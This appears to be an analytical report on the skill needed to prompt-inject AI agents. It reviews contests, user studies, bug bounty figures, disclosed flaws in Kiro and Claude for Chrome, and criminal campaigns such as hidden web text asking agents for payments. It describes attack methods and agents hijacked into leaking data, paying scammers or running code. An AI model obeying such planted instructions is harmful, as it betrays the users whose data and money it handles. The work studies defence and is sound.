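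Players who succeeded also needed more messages when there was a defence. On GPT-4 in the general chatbot, they averaged 1.4 messages with no defence, 4.7 against the short instruction and 86.6 against the combination.

In Lakera's later game, Gandalf Agent Breaker, players attack ten simulated agents instead of trying to extract a password. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports 194,331 different attacks from 947 players, of which 10,935 succeeded. The paper doesn't break the results down by player, but it does show how much the attacks varied in quality. The researchers reran attacks on several models and scored them from 0 to 1. The best 210 averaged 0.56, while the weaker set they released publicly averaged 0.18. A player who succeeds once may still be far from writing an attack that works across models.

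### Stacked defences on an email assistant

One contest closely resembled the rival florist's attack on Anna. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge, organized mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which players wrote an email to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a particular message to an address the organizers had specified. Players couldn't read the assistant's answers, and after each submission they learned only whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message to the right address.

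The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 292 teams and about 371,000 submissions, of which fewer than 1 per cent succeeded. In the hardest scenario, the assistant had to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. The share of teams that eventually managed this on GPT-4o-mini depended on the defence:

- 60 per cent against a classifier that scans the text for injections
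- 53 per cent against "spotlighting", which marks outside text as data
- 44 per cent against a detector that monitors the model's internal activity
- 32 per cent against a second language model acting as a judge
- 17 per cent against all four together

These are percentages of the teams that tried each version, and teams chose which versions to try. Better teams may have been more willing to try the full set of defences. If so, 17 per cent overstates how well an average team would have done.

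Averaged over all scenarios, successful teams also made more failed submissions before beating the judge (506) than before beating the classifier (89), although the numbers varied widely between teams.

Stacking defences works partly because attackers must evade detection and still get the assistant to act, and these aims conflict. About 19 per cent of the emails that a defence flagged got the assistant to use its email tool, compared with 4 per cent of those that escaped detection. A blunt command is more likely to make the assistant act, but it is also easier to detect than a subtle hint. Some of the undetected emails were only probes, so the real trade-off may be weaker than it appears here.

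Getting past both doesn't always take technical language. One successful email read like a reminder from a stressed colleague promising pizza and beer in return. But many of the best teams used forged markup, the more technical method that some Gray Swan players had also used. Several prizewinners became co-authors of the paper, and its authors include employees of the security companies Trend Micro, SK Shieldus and HiddenLayer.

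A second phase in spring 2025 used stronger versions of the defences and also blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed too many things at once to tell which improvement mattered most.

### A floor for each level of defence

The minimum skill needed for prompt injection therefore depends on the level of defence. The contests are good evidence that this minimum rises as defenders add layers, but not of how much expertise each level requires. To measure that, researchers would need to know what players could do before they started.

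The model itself is a layer of defence. In February 2026, Irarrázaval invited readers of a technology forum to steal a secret from his email agent (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of security instructions. By June, according to Willison (2026), 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had succeeded.

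This is good evidence that a casual attacker is unlikely to get past a strong model with a few emails. It is weaker evidence about persistent attackers, because people made only about three attempts each, probably far fewer than most successful teams in Microsoft's contest needed. The agent also inferred from the volume of email that it was part of a security exercise and started skipping messages that looked like attacks. The same model was much easier to hijack in Anthropic's tests when it operated a computer through its screen, so the skill an attacker needs also depends on what the agent is doing.

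Defenders can further raise the minimum skill an attack requires by limiting the number of tries. Pfister and colleagues calculated that ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past all their defences. An attacker then can't make up for a lack of skill by sending hundreds of messages, unless he can keep opening new accounts.

These protections also burden legitimate users, which may discourage companies from using them. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their detectors on 1,000 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron, at least one detector flagged 10 per cent of them. If Anna's assistant ignored one customer email in ten, she would probably switch the protection off. The text classifier flagged none of the emails, but more teams had beaten it than any other defence.

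## Untrained people and deliberately simple attacks

Contest players are self-selected, so evidence about everyone else has to come from other studies. Researchers have watched beginners write attacks, traced how attack texts spread between people, and built deliberately simple attacks.

### Beginners and persuaders

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to get a believable fake news story out of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which normally refused. This is a jailbreak, so the participants only had to talk to the model. All had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. The researchers called this half novices and the other half experts. Participants saw no example attacks and could try as often as they liked.

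Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. Many then added little more than an order to ignore the rules, which also failed. Some later invented pretexts, such as claiming that the story would keep people safe. Everyone who used this type of pretext got at least one detailed answer. The novices' ideas were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated prompts already circulating online.

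The experts still got detailed answers more often and found more ways to succeed, while some novices never succeeded. Access to ChatGPT as a helper made no statistically significant difference. The participants also needed patience, since they produced at least 766 failed prompts, or more than eight each.

This jailbreak required little skill, but the request was mild and the model is now old. The study also counted anyone who rated themselves 6 or higher as an expert, so it can't show how far beginners were behind real specialists.

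In a less formal test in November 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues talked to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. It took one reporter more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius to declare a free-for-all, and a colleague got it to cut all prices to zero by citing an invented company rule. Anthropic switched to a newer model and added a second agent as a supervisor, but the same reporter fooled both with forged board documents.

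None of this took technical knowledge, but it did take time and a talent for persuasion, which investigative reporters use in their work. Two people carried out all three takeovers. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to Claude users.

### Learning an attack by copying it

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen and colleagues examined whether people who suffer a prompt injection later use it themselves. Their data come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account. Players also tried to talk other players' models into granting access. They could read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. Between June 2023 and February 2024, 3,244 players made about 416,000 attacks on others, and 7.9 per cent succeeded.

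The researchers compared each attack a player received with up to five others that were sent to similar accounts at the same time but never reached that player. When an attack beat a player, the player used it against someone else within a week in 10.0 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent for attacks the player hadn't received. The gap was between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points in four versions of this comparison. Players reused only 0.7 per cent of the attacks that had failed against them, and 1.0 per cent of near misses, in which the model's reply began by granting access but didn't count as a success under the game's rules.

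The 10 per cent is a share of attacks, not of victims. Players who were already attacking frequently did most of the copying. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, a successful attack was 17.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one, compared with 0.4 points among players who had made none.

Only six players made their first attack with a text they had received, so Chen and colleagues are right to conclude that receiving an attack was rarely how players began. But only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first one, so the six are 8 per cent of those who could have started this way. The account totals are better evidence, because at least 1,171 of the 4,415 accounts that players attacked never attacked anyone. Many of the owners of those 1,171 accounts had probably lost interest in the game, however, since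 owners returned within a week after only 27 per cent of break-ins.

Copied attacks succeeded more often than new ones. Texts that a player had received before first using them succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for texts that the player was the first to use. Part of this gap exists because players chose texts they had seen work, but a beginner with access to a log can do the same. The advantage shrinks once defenders react. After targets changed their defences, the exact text that had beaten them succeeded 36 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

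Unlike typical victims, these players had chosen a game that rewarded attacks and carried no legal risk. The models also dated from 2023. The study is good evidence of how attacks spread among people who already attack, but we can't use it to predict whether Anna would send a competitor an injection she found in her inbox.

Job applicants are much closer to the general public. Many employers use AI to rank résumés, and some applicants hide instructions to the AI in theirs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this practice systematically in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that at least 1 per cent of 200,000 real résumés contained such instructions, and that the practice is growing quickly as tutorials, templates and videos spread.

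The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in a higher share of the résumés it scans with AI, about 10 per cent, according to The Star's *recruiters use ai to scan resumes applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). But hidden text includes the older trick of adding invisible keywords, so the 1 per cent is a better estimate for prompt injection. Both figures count attempts, whether or not the applicant got an interview. Still, at least 2,000 résumés in one sample is strong evidence that people with no background in security will try an attack when the template is free and they stand to gain.

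### Simple attacks on commercial agents

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that an attacker needs no understanding of machine learning. Their main target was Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. They put posts on Reddit that sent the agent to a website they controlled, which contained more instructions.

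Once the agent reached such a post, it gave away the user's credit card details in 10 of 10 trials, downloaded and ran an untrusted file in 10 of 10, and sent a fraudulent email from the user's account in 10 of 10. The plainest posts worked best. Attacks on MultiOn, another web agent, also succeeded, but the product went offline before the researchers could count trials. In a separate test, they planted one document in a database of more than 10,000, and the research assistant PaperQA retrieved it in all 100 trials when asked for the best method.

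Ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, which is still very high. But the credit card trials all used the same post, so they measure how reliably that post worked on one agent. A beginner's first attempt might succeed much less often.

When Li and colleagues gave the agent a direct link to the malicious website, the attack failed in all 10 trials. This result is better evidence about the skill floor, because a beginner who tried only the direct route would have failed and might never have guessed that a detour through Reddit would help. Now that the researchers have published the detour, others can repeat it.

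Repeating this kind of attack still takes work. For the credit card attack, the researchers registered a domain, built a convincing product website, got it into Google's index and wrote several posts. The skills involved are common but not universal. Li and colleagues also call for automated testing because, they say, attacking agents is currently "time consuming".

### What an attacker gains by knowing the target

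*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker benefits from knowing names. The researchers planted text telling a simulated banking agent, running on GPT-4o, to email a customer's personal data to the attacker. The text addressed the model and claimed to come from the user.

| Names in the planted text | Attack success rate (%) |
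|---|---|
| None | 12.69 |
| Wrong user | 11.1 |
| Wrong model | 11.1 |
| Correct model | 14.25 |
| Correct user | 15.8 |
| Both correct | 16.79 |

Getting both names right raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. A wrong guess lowered it by 1.59 points. These differences may come from very few cases. The main experiment had 64 combinations of user task and injection, and if the researchers used the same 64 here, the right names added two or three successes and a wrong guess removed one.

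Names are also the easiest details to find. Anna's is probably on her shop's website, and the company that sells her assistant may advertise which model it uses. Alizadeh and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had information that is harder to find, such as how the system retrieved data. Their comparison therefore measures how much knowing the names adds to that information, and is weak evidence about the value of reconnaissance as a whole.

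Knowing how an agent behaves seems to help an attacker much more. In the same study, asking only for the customer's password never worked on five of the six models. Asking for other personal data but not the password worked 93 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that light rewording to suit the target raised successes from 7 to 39 on one simulated website and from 14 to 35 on another, though the sample was small.

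An attacker can learn such things about a popular product by opening an account and experimenting, which takes more patience than expertise. But he can't experiment like this on a company's in-house agent.

### The tasks that experimenters supplied

Most of these studies tested the writing of an attack and little else.

| Evidence | What the attackers did | What the organizers supplied | What the test left out |
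|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Wrote the text | The target and access to it | Making a gain, avoiding detection |
| Chen and colleagues | Chose an account; wrote or copied the text | A list of accounts, delivery, an automatic payout in virtual money | Avoiding detection |
| Li and colleagues | Wrote the text; built the posts and website | In the counted trials, an agent already at the post, with private data to steal | Using the stolen data |
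| Alizadeh and colleagues | Adapted a known template | The target, knowledge of the system, delivery | Using the stolen data, avoiding detection |

In the last two studies, the researchers carried out the attacks themselves. Experts can write a simple text because they know which complications to leave out, so a simple attack by them doesn't prove that a novice would have come up with it.

The job applicants did all six tasks themselves, but most of these were easy. Employers advertise for résumés and feed them to the AI, so applicants don't have to search for a target or trick anyone into opening the file. White text hides the instruction from people, and applicants need no accomplice to collect the gain, which is an interview. Stealing money from a stranger's agent is much harder, and none of these studies tested whether an untrained person could do it.

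### Whether simple attacks still work

Most of this evidence comes from older models in artificial settings, and nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' trials on the agents of 2026. In the closest test, *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from live web pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rebuilt the pages with fictional details and added injections from an earlier benchmark, which make up about a sixth of the collection. They then tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on a sample of 1,024 tasks.

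The unrevised injections succeeded on only 0.5 to 4.0 per cent of tasks. When software could revise each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts in total, attacks succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five models. The software had access to the agent's response to each attempt, which someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see.

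Better models can't fully explain why the original texts failed. Kimi K2, a model from 2025, resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 did, but the revised texts succeeded against it on 95 per cent of tasks. Many of the original texts were probably poor or written for a different agent. In about a quarter of the collection, the injection was in a different language from the page around it, most often English on a non-English page. This looks like the work of people who paste a text without adapting it, which rarely succeeds against current models.

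Repetition may partly make up for a weak prompt. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to get sensitive information out of a group of cooperating agents with a plain prompt. The prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but worked in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial. They conclude that repetition can overcome an agent's instructions. Luck would explain the result equally well. If each message had a 6 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 messages would work about 60 per cent of the time, and five single messages would all fail about three times in four.

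## Bug bounty reports and published flaws in deployed agents

Most of the agents in these studies were simulations or products that have since changed. Bug bounty reports cover products in daily use, and the people who file them pick their own targets and do their own reconnaissance.

### How a report becomes a payment

A company with a bug bounty publishes which products it wants outsiders to test and what rewards it offers. Someone who finds a flaw submits a report, often through a platform like HackerOne. Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the report should give clear steps for reproducing the flaw and demonstrate its impact.

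After a bug bounty report is submitted, someone has to check it. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company handles reports from its HackerOne programme. HackerOne's AI screens each report first. A senior engineer at Elastic then needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report to decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether to try reproducing it. Elastic now uses an AI agent for much of this work, at about $2 per report, though a person still makes the final decision. Checking a report includes asking who the realistic attacker would be and whether they already have access that would let them do the same damage. If they do, the flaw adds little risk.

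Rewards vary with the severity of the flaw. The security company Sophos offers up to $80,000 for one flaw, but Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the company has paid $599,695 for 1,343 flaws since December 2017, an average of about $447 per flaw.

A valid bug bounty report is good evidence that someone found a real flaw that the company cared about. The number of reports can't give an attack success rate, because each report counts once whether the finder sent the agent two messages or 5,000, and people who tried and found nothing aren't counted.

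### What HackerOne's figures count

HackerOne (2025) announced in October that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540 per cent in a year. Valid reports of all AI vulnerabilities had risen by 210 per cent, and the number of customer programmes that included AI had risen by 270 per cent, to 1,121. The table divides each growth factor by the growth in programmes. The figure for rewards comes from the full report, the *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025).

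| Measure | Increase (%) | Growth factor | Growth per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid prompt injection reports | 540 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| All valid AI reports | 210 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | 339 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Programmes with AI | 270 | 3.7 | |

Much of the rise in prompt injection reports therefore came from growth in the number of programmes. If each programme had kept receiving these reports at the old rate, the total would still have grown 3.7-fold. The number of AI reports of all types per programme fell by about 16 per cent. More people were also looking for flaws, as the share of surveyed researchers who work on AI systems rose from 9 to 19 per cent. The average reward for a valid AI report rose by about 40 per cent, which may have attracted more skilled researchers.

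The press release describes the 1,121 programmes as ones that "included AI in scope", but the full report also counts programmes that had only received a valid AI report. A prompt injection report could therefore add a programme to the total, so dividing by that total is partly circular.

In a November 2026 interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years. This must be a different count from the earlier one, which nearly quadrupled in the first year, unless that number then fell by almost half. She was probably leaving out programmes that had only received a report. If the narrower count had at most doubled by mid-2025, prompt injection reports per programme grew at least 3.2-fold that year, not 1.7-fold. The true growth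 could be anywhere in this range.

The 2026 figures don't show whether the growth continued. According to HackerOne (2026), valid AI reports rose by 222 per cent in two years. If the company counted them the same way both times, nearly all of that growth came in the first year, and reports rose by only about 4 per cent in the second. HackerOne's summary reports a 557 per cent rise in leaks of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) but has no figure for prompt injection.

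### The flood of AI-written reports

Reports of flaws in all types of software increased sharply in 2026. Elastic received over 1,390 in the first half of the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. HackerOne's submissions were up 76 per cent on the year before and reached a record in March, according to TechIntelPro (2026). Lee dates the surge to February, when more advanced AI models came out. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that AI contributed. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, asks researchers whether they used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16 per cent in late November 2025 to about 66 per cent the following spring. Splunk cautions that such figures don't prove AI caused every increase.

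Several companies have restricted or closed their bug bounty programmes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after complaining about "AI slop". According to Splunk, Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI suspended its public one. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple capped the number of open reports (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

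Most submissions fail, as they did before AI. Sophos has paid for 19 per cent of the 7,091 submissions it has received since 2017. Across HackerOne, about 25 per cent of findings were confirmed as exploitable in the spring of 2026. Elastic's AI agent rejects roughly 70 per cent of reports without trying to reproduce them, even though HackerOne has already screened out the worst. These shares aren't directly comparable, because the first counts payments, the second confirmed flaws and the third reports that failed a first analysis.

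Sophos also reports how many people took part in its programme, which is rare. About 420 researchers participated in 2025, and Sophos rewarded just over 52 reports. At most about one researcher in eight earned a reward, even though they had chosen to enter and could pick their own targets.

Valid reports have grown much more slowly than submissions. HackerOne counted about 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025 and 92,194 in the year to June 2026, an increase of 9 per cent. Submissions surged only in the last five months of that period, and companies may not have checked all of the new reports yet. Still, attempts can evidently rise quickly without a similar rise in successes, whether because more people are trying or because each person tries more often.

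Michael Skelton, head of operations at HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, attributes the numbers to two groups, according to Sophos. He says a growing crowd uses AI in a "somewhat uninformed way" and submits low-quality reports, while skilled researchers find one way around a customer's access controls and then use AI to look for the same weakness across all of that customer's systems.

Sprague similarly says AI is good at finding familiar types of bugs at scale but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68 per cent of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. Both companies sell access to human hackers, so they have an interest in this view.

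Automation can also produce valid reports. In 2025, fully autonomous agents submitted over 560 of them to HackerOne, 49 per cent of their total submissions. They mostly found simple, familiar flaws. The people who built the agents were presumably more capable than someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form. But HackerOne's figures don't cover the builders' training, so report counts can't show whether AI makes novices better attackers.

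The large number of bug bounty reports is evidence that many people will try when an attempt takes almost no effort or money, might pay and carries no legal risk. Attackers of AI agents share the first two conditions, but they do face legal risk.

### Three flaws in products people use

Unlike the totals, reports of individual flaws describe what the finder had to work out. Two of the three flaws below were in Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the third was in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

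The first flaw became public on 27 August 2026, in The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers*. The security company Mindgard found it, and AVID (2026), a database of AI flaws, credits Aaron Portnoy. The attacker puts instructions in the name of a folder in a software project. If a developer opens the project in a particular way and sends the agent any message, the agent reads private files and copies their contents into the editor's settings. Another editor feature then uses those settings to contact a website, and this sends the data to the attacker.

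Writing the instructions was probably easy. The expertise went into learning the target's tools, because Portnoy had to discover that the agent could change a setting that the editor would later turn into a web request. A criminal would also need to get a developer to open the project through its workspace file, since opening the folder directly didn't trigger the attack.

The published difficulty rating of "low" applies to carrying out the attack, not discovering it. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* dates both the discovery and the report of the flaw to 11 December 2025. Mindgard had found another leak in the same editor four days earlier, listed in *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Steering File*, and the later attack built on it. The work may therefore have taken only days, but it was done by someone who already knew the product well. Amazon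 fixed the flaw on 15 January, 35 days after the report.

*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the other Kiro flaw, which Fishbein, of the security company Intezer, found with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. They hid instructions in a web page in tiny white letters. Kiro followed the instructions and added an entry to the file that lists its external tools. That file also contains the commands for starting each tool, so Kiro then ran the researchers' code on the developer's computer. Kiro normally asks the user before it does anything risky, but it could edit this file without asking.

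The hidden text was mostly plain English, and the attack worked within one or two attempts. That may overstate how reliably the attack works, because in the published demonstration the developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. Someone who asked only for a summary might have been harder to attack, and Fishbein notes that Kiro sometimes summarized the page and ignored the hidden part. As with Mindgard's flaw, the expertise lay in knowing how the editor worked. Fishbein doesn't say how long the research took. The researchers reported the flaw on 11 February 2026, and Amazon told them on 3 April that it had fixed the problem.

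An attacker could exploit a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser, without writing a prompt. The attack was one of four on AI agents published within about ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026). The extension has nine built-in tasks, including one for Gmail, that a user starts with a click. It never checked whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security found the flaw, and the company demonstrated it with only six lines of code.

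Those six lines are a poor measure of the work, because Sharma had to know how browsers distinguish real clicks from simulated ones and notice that the extension didn't check. He could also draw on earlier work. OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar* connects the flaw to Anthropic's fix for a similar one earlier in the year. LayerX also showed that scripts running on Claude's website could give the extension commands.

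An attacker would also have to get the forged click into a stranger's browser. Manifold tested it by pasting the code into the browser's developer console, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, but a criminal would have to get the victim to install a malicious extension or take over one the victim already used. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, so only users who had switched on a mode called "Act without asking" were exposed to a silent attack.

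Manifold reported this flaw and a related one through Anthropic's bounty programme on 21 May, according to TechRadar, and both still worked in the version released on 7 July. IT-Branschen reports that Anthropic was already tracking the forged clicks as part of a larger security effort and classed the second finding as "informative". Anthropic's total of valid reports may therefore include neither finding, depending on how its programme counts such cases.

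None of these accounts describes an attack on real users through the three flaws. This absence is weak evidence that nobody exploited them, because a developer whose files leaked might never connect the leak to Kiro.

The people who found these three flaws all worked for security companies, and their discoveries depended on knowledge of ordinary software, such as settings files and browser events. They could also install the products and take them apart. Anna's rival could do the same with her email assistant, but he would need to know what to look for.

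### Finding a flaw and reusing it

Fishbein's post includes a working demonstration, so a reader who can run a small web server could copy the attack without understanding why it works.

But a copied attack doesn't work for long. Amazon fixed the flaw Fishbein described more than three months before his post appeared in July, and Mindgard's flaw became public seven months after it was fixed. By then, either attack would work only on developers who hadn't updated their editor. Manifold published its attack while it still worked, so someone who copied the six lines could have used them on current versions if they could get them into a victim's browser.

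These attacks are also less reusable than the best templates from Gray Swan's contest, which worked on many models. Text that tells Kiro to change one of its settings files does not work against Anna's email assistant, which has no such file.

Looking for a new version of a published flaw falls between copying an attack and inventing one. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* showed in 2025 that the Kiro editor could reconfigure itself and run an attacker's code. Embrace The Red reported this to Amazon on 15 July, the day Kiro came out, and Amazon had fixed it by 5 August. Mindgard's two flaws followed in December and Fishbein's in February. In June 2026, Amazon fixed another flaw, which let planted instructions change files that could make the editor run commands. Anyone who had read the first report knew what type of weakness to look for, even though the original attack no longer worked.

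Published flaws can lower the minimum skill needed to attack AI agents, because other people can learn a method from each one. Finding a similar flaw still takes technical knowledge, but less originality. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) finds that automation and AI tools are shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, though its data cover software in general, not AI agents.

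### Who is missing from the reports

Bounties reward the first person to find a flaw. If 50 people report the same flaw, 49 of the reports are duplicates, and a count of distinct flaws includes it only once. Those 49 reports would be the most useful evidence for estimating the skill floor, because they would show that the flaw was easy to find. Lee says duplicates have become more common in programmes that cover open-source code, where many researchers point the same AI scanning tools at the same files. Duplicates there may only show that many people have the same tool.

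The reports also rarely include the finder's training. HackerOne's survey of more than 1,820 researchers is the best substitute. About 44 per cent called themselves independent security researchers, 38 per cent were cybersecurity professionals and roughly a tenth were students. Pharmacists and assembly line workers each made up about 0.1 per cent, or one or two people. The survey doesn't connect backgrounds to findings, so it can't show whether the students found any of the prompt injections. The "independent" group could also include both experienced researchers and beginners.

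Some skilled people have no reason to use a bounty programme. Embrace The Red notes that Amazon had no public bounty that would pay for the blog's research on Kiro. Security companies can still profit from the publicity such work brings, but an amateur who needs the money would probably look for flaws elsewhere.

Criminals have the least reason to report a flaw, since the company would then fix something they want to use, but some may report flaws anyway. In 2022, Sophos paid a pseudonymous researcher $20,000 for reporting a flaw in its products, and later discovered that attackers had been exploiting it before the report arrived. Sophos doesn't have enough evidence to say that the researcher was involved in the attacks, but it suspects that someone may have exploited the flaw first and then collected the bounty.

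## Attacks by criminals on agents in use

Criminals don't report what they find, so evidence about their attacks on AI agents comes mostly from security companies and researchers who scan the web. This evidence includes many attempts but very few confirmed victims.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a web page disguised as the manual for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The security company found that the attacker had filled the page with search keywords so that an agent looking for help with a coding error might find it. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent that it needed a $3 developer licence to fix the error and explained how to pay by card or cryptocurrency. An agent that sent the cryptocurrency would receive a fake licence key.

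Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten software projects, each linking to a site of this kind. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the other sites contained requests for small payments for things like market analyses and settling copyright disputes.

The methods were crude. The attackers used keyword stuffing and invisible text, which spammers have long used to fool search engines, and SC Media points out that the payment code had the excessive comments typical of AI-generated code. Setting up ten websites and a way to collect card payments probably took more work than writing the instructions.

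There is no evidence that any agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier scams. Some agents could have paid by card without Zscaler knowing, because card payments wouldn't show up in the wallet. Even a $3 payment could have come from a person, because the page also asked human visitors to buy the licence.

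Zscaler then tested whether agents would pay by giving one a payment tool with no spending limit and running it on 26 models, in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest model to hijack in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. The test shows only what might happen if an agent able to make payments reached the page, although Zscaler says it demonstrates "measurable real-world impact".

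A second campaign imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed models to treat it as the official one, presumably so that they would send people there. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site as official when they were also given the real one. When the real site was missing, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site if it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it if the model was given only the fake site.

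Zscaler reported no financial losses from these campaigns, but OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, soon described them as "resulting in financial losses". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Incident counts drawn from databases like this one may therefore include victims who don't exist.

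### Hidden instructions across the web

Zscaler's pages are a tiny and unusual part of the hidden instructions on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for typical injection phrases. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two further sources, which they searched specifically for injections, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

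| Purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stopping AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of the injections, about one in 1,200, were written to steal data, and 9 of those targeted only the model's standing instructions. Another 157 were written to make an agent run commands, such as deleting a database. Website operators placed 78 per cent of the injections on their own sites, often to keep AI scrapers away. Most people who write prompt injections on the web are therefore not criminals in any ordinary sense.

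Criminals also rarely write new injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections, and nearly all of them were direct instructions to the model to drop its task and do something else. The search method may partly explain this pattern, because searching for known phrases finds blunt commands more easily than subtle pretexts. It could miss a page that presents a payment as a routine licence fee.

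Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections on 13 models. The highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, for a smaller model reading the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning several monthly versions of the same archive. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious attempts looked like experiments by individual website owners, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

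Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, and if they were small, the increase may mean little. A rise from 25 pages to 33, for example, is 32 per cent. The archive leaves out most social media, and neither scan covered email, which is how the rival florist would reach Anna's assistant.

### Tools for sale on criminal forums

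Criminals can now buy software that writes injections for them. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes generators that its researchers saw advertised on closed forums (covered in Underhill, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, August 2026). Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. The four types of generator hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages.

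The calendar tool has the most obvious advantage for an attacker, because the user may not have to accept or even open the invitation. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may read the planted text while summarizing the day's meetings. In Proofpoint's example, the text tells the assistant to upload data to a location the attacker controls and then delete the instructions.

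Other products look less impressive. One PDF contains a one-line instruction to email every spreadsheet to the attacker, but the instruction is in a part of the file that an agent may never process. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doesn't report the number of buyers, the success rate or the number of victims.

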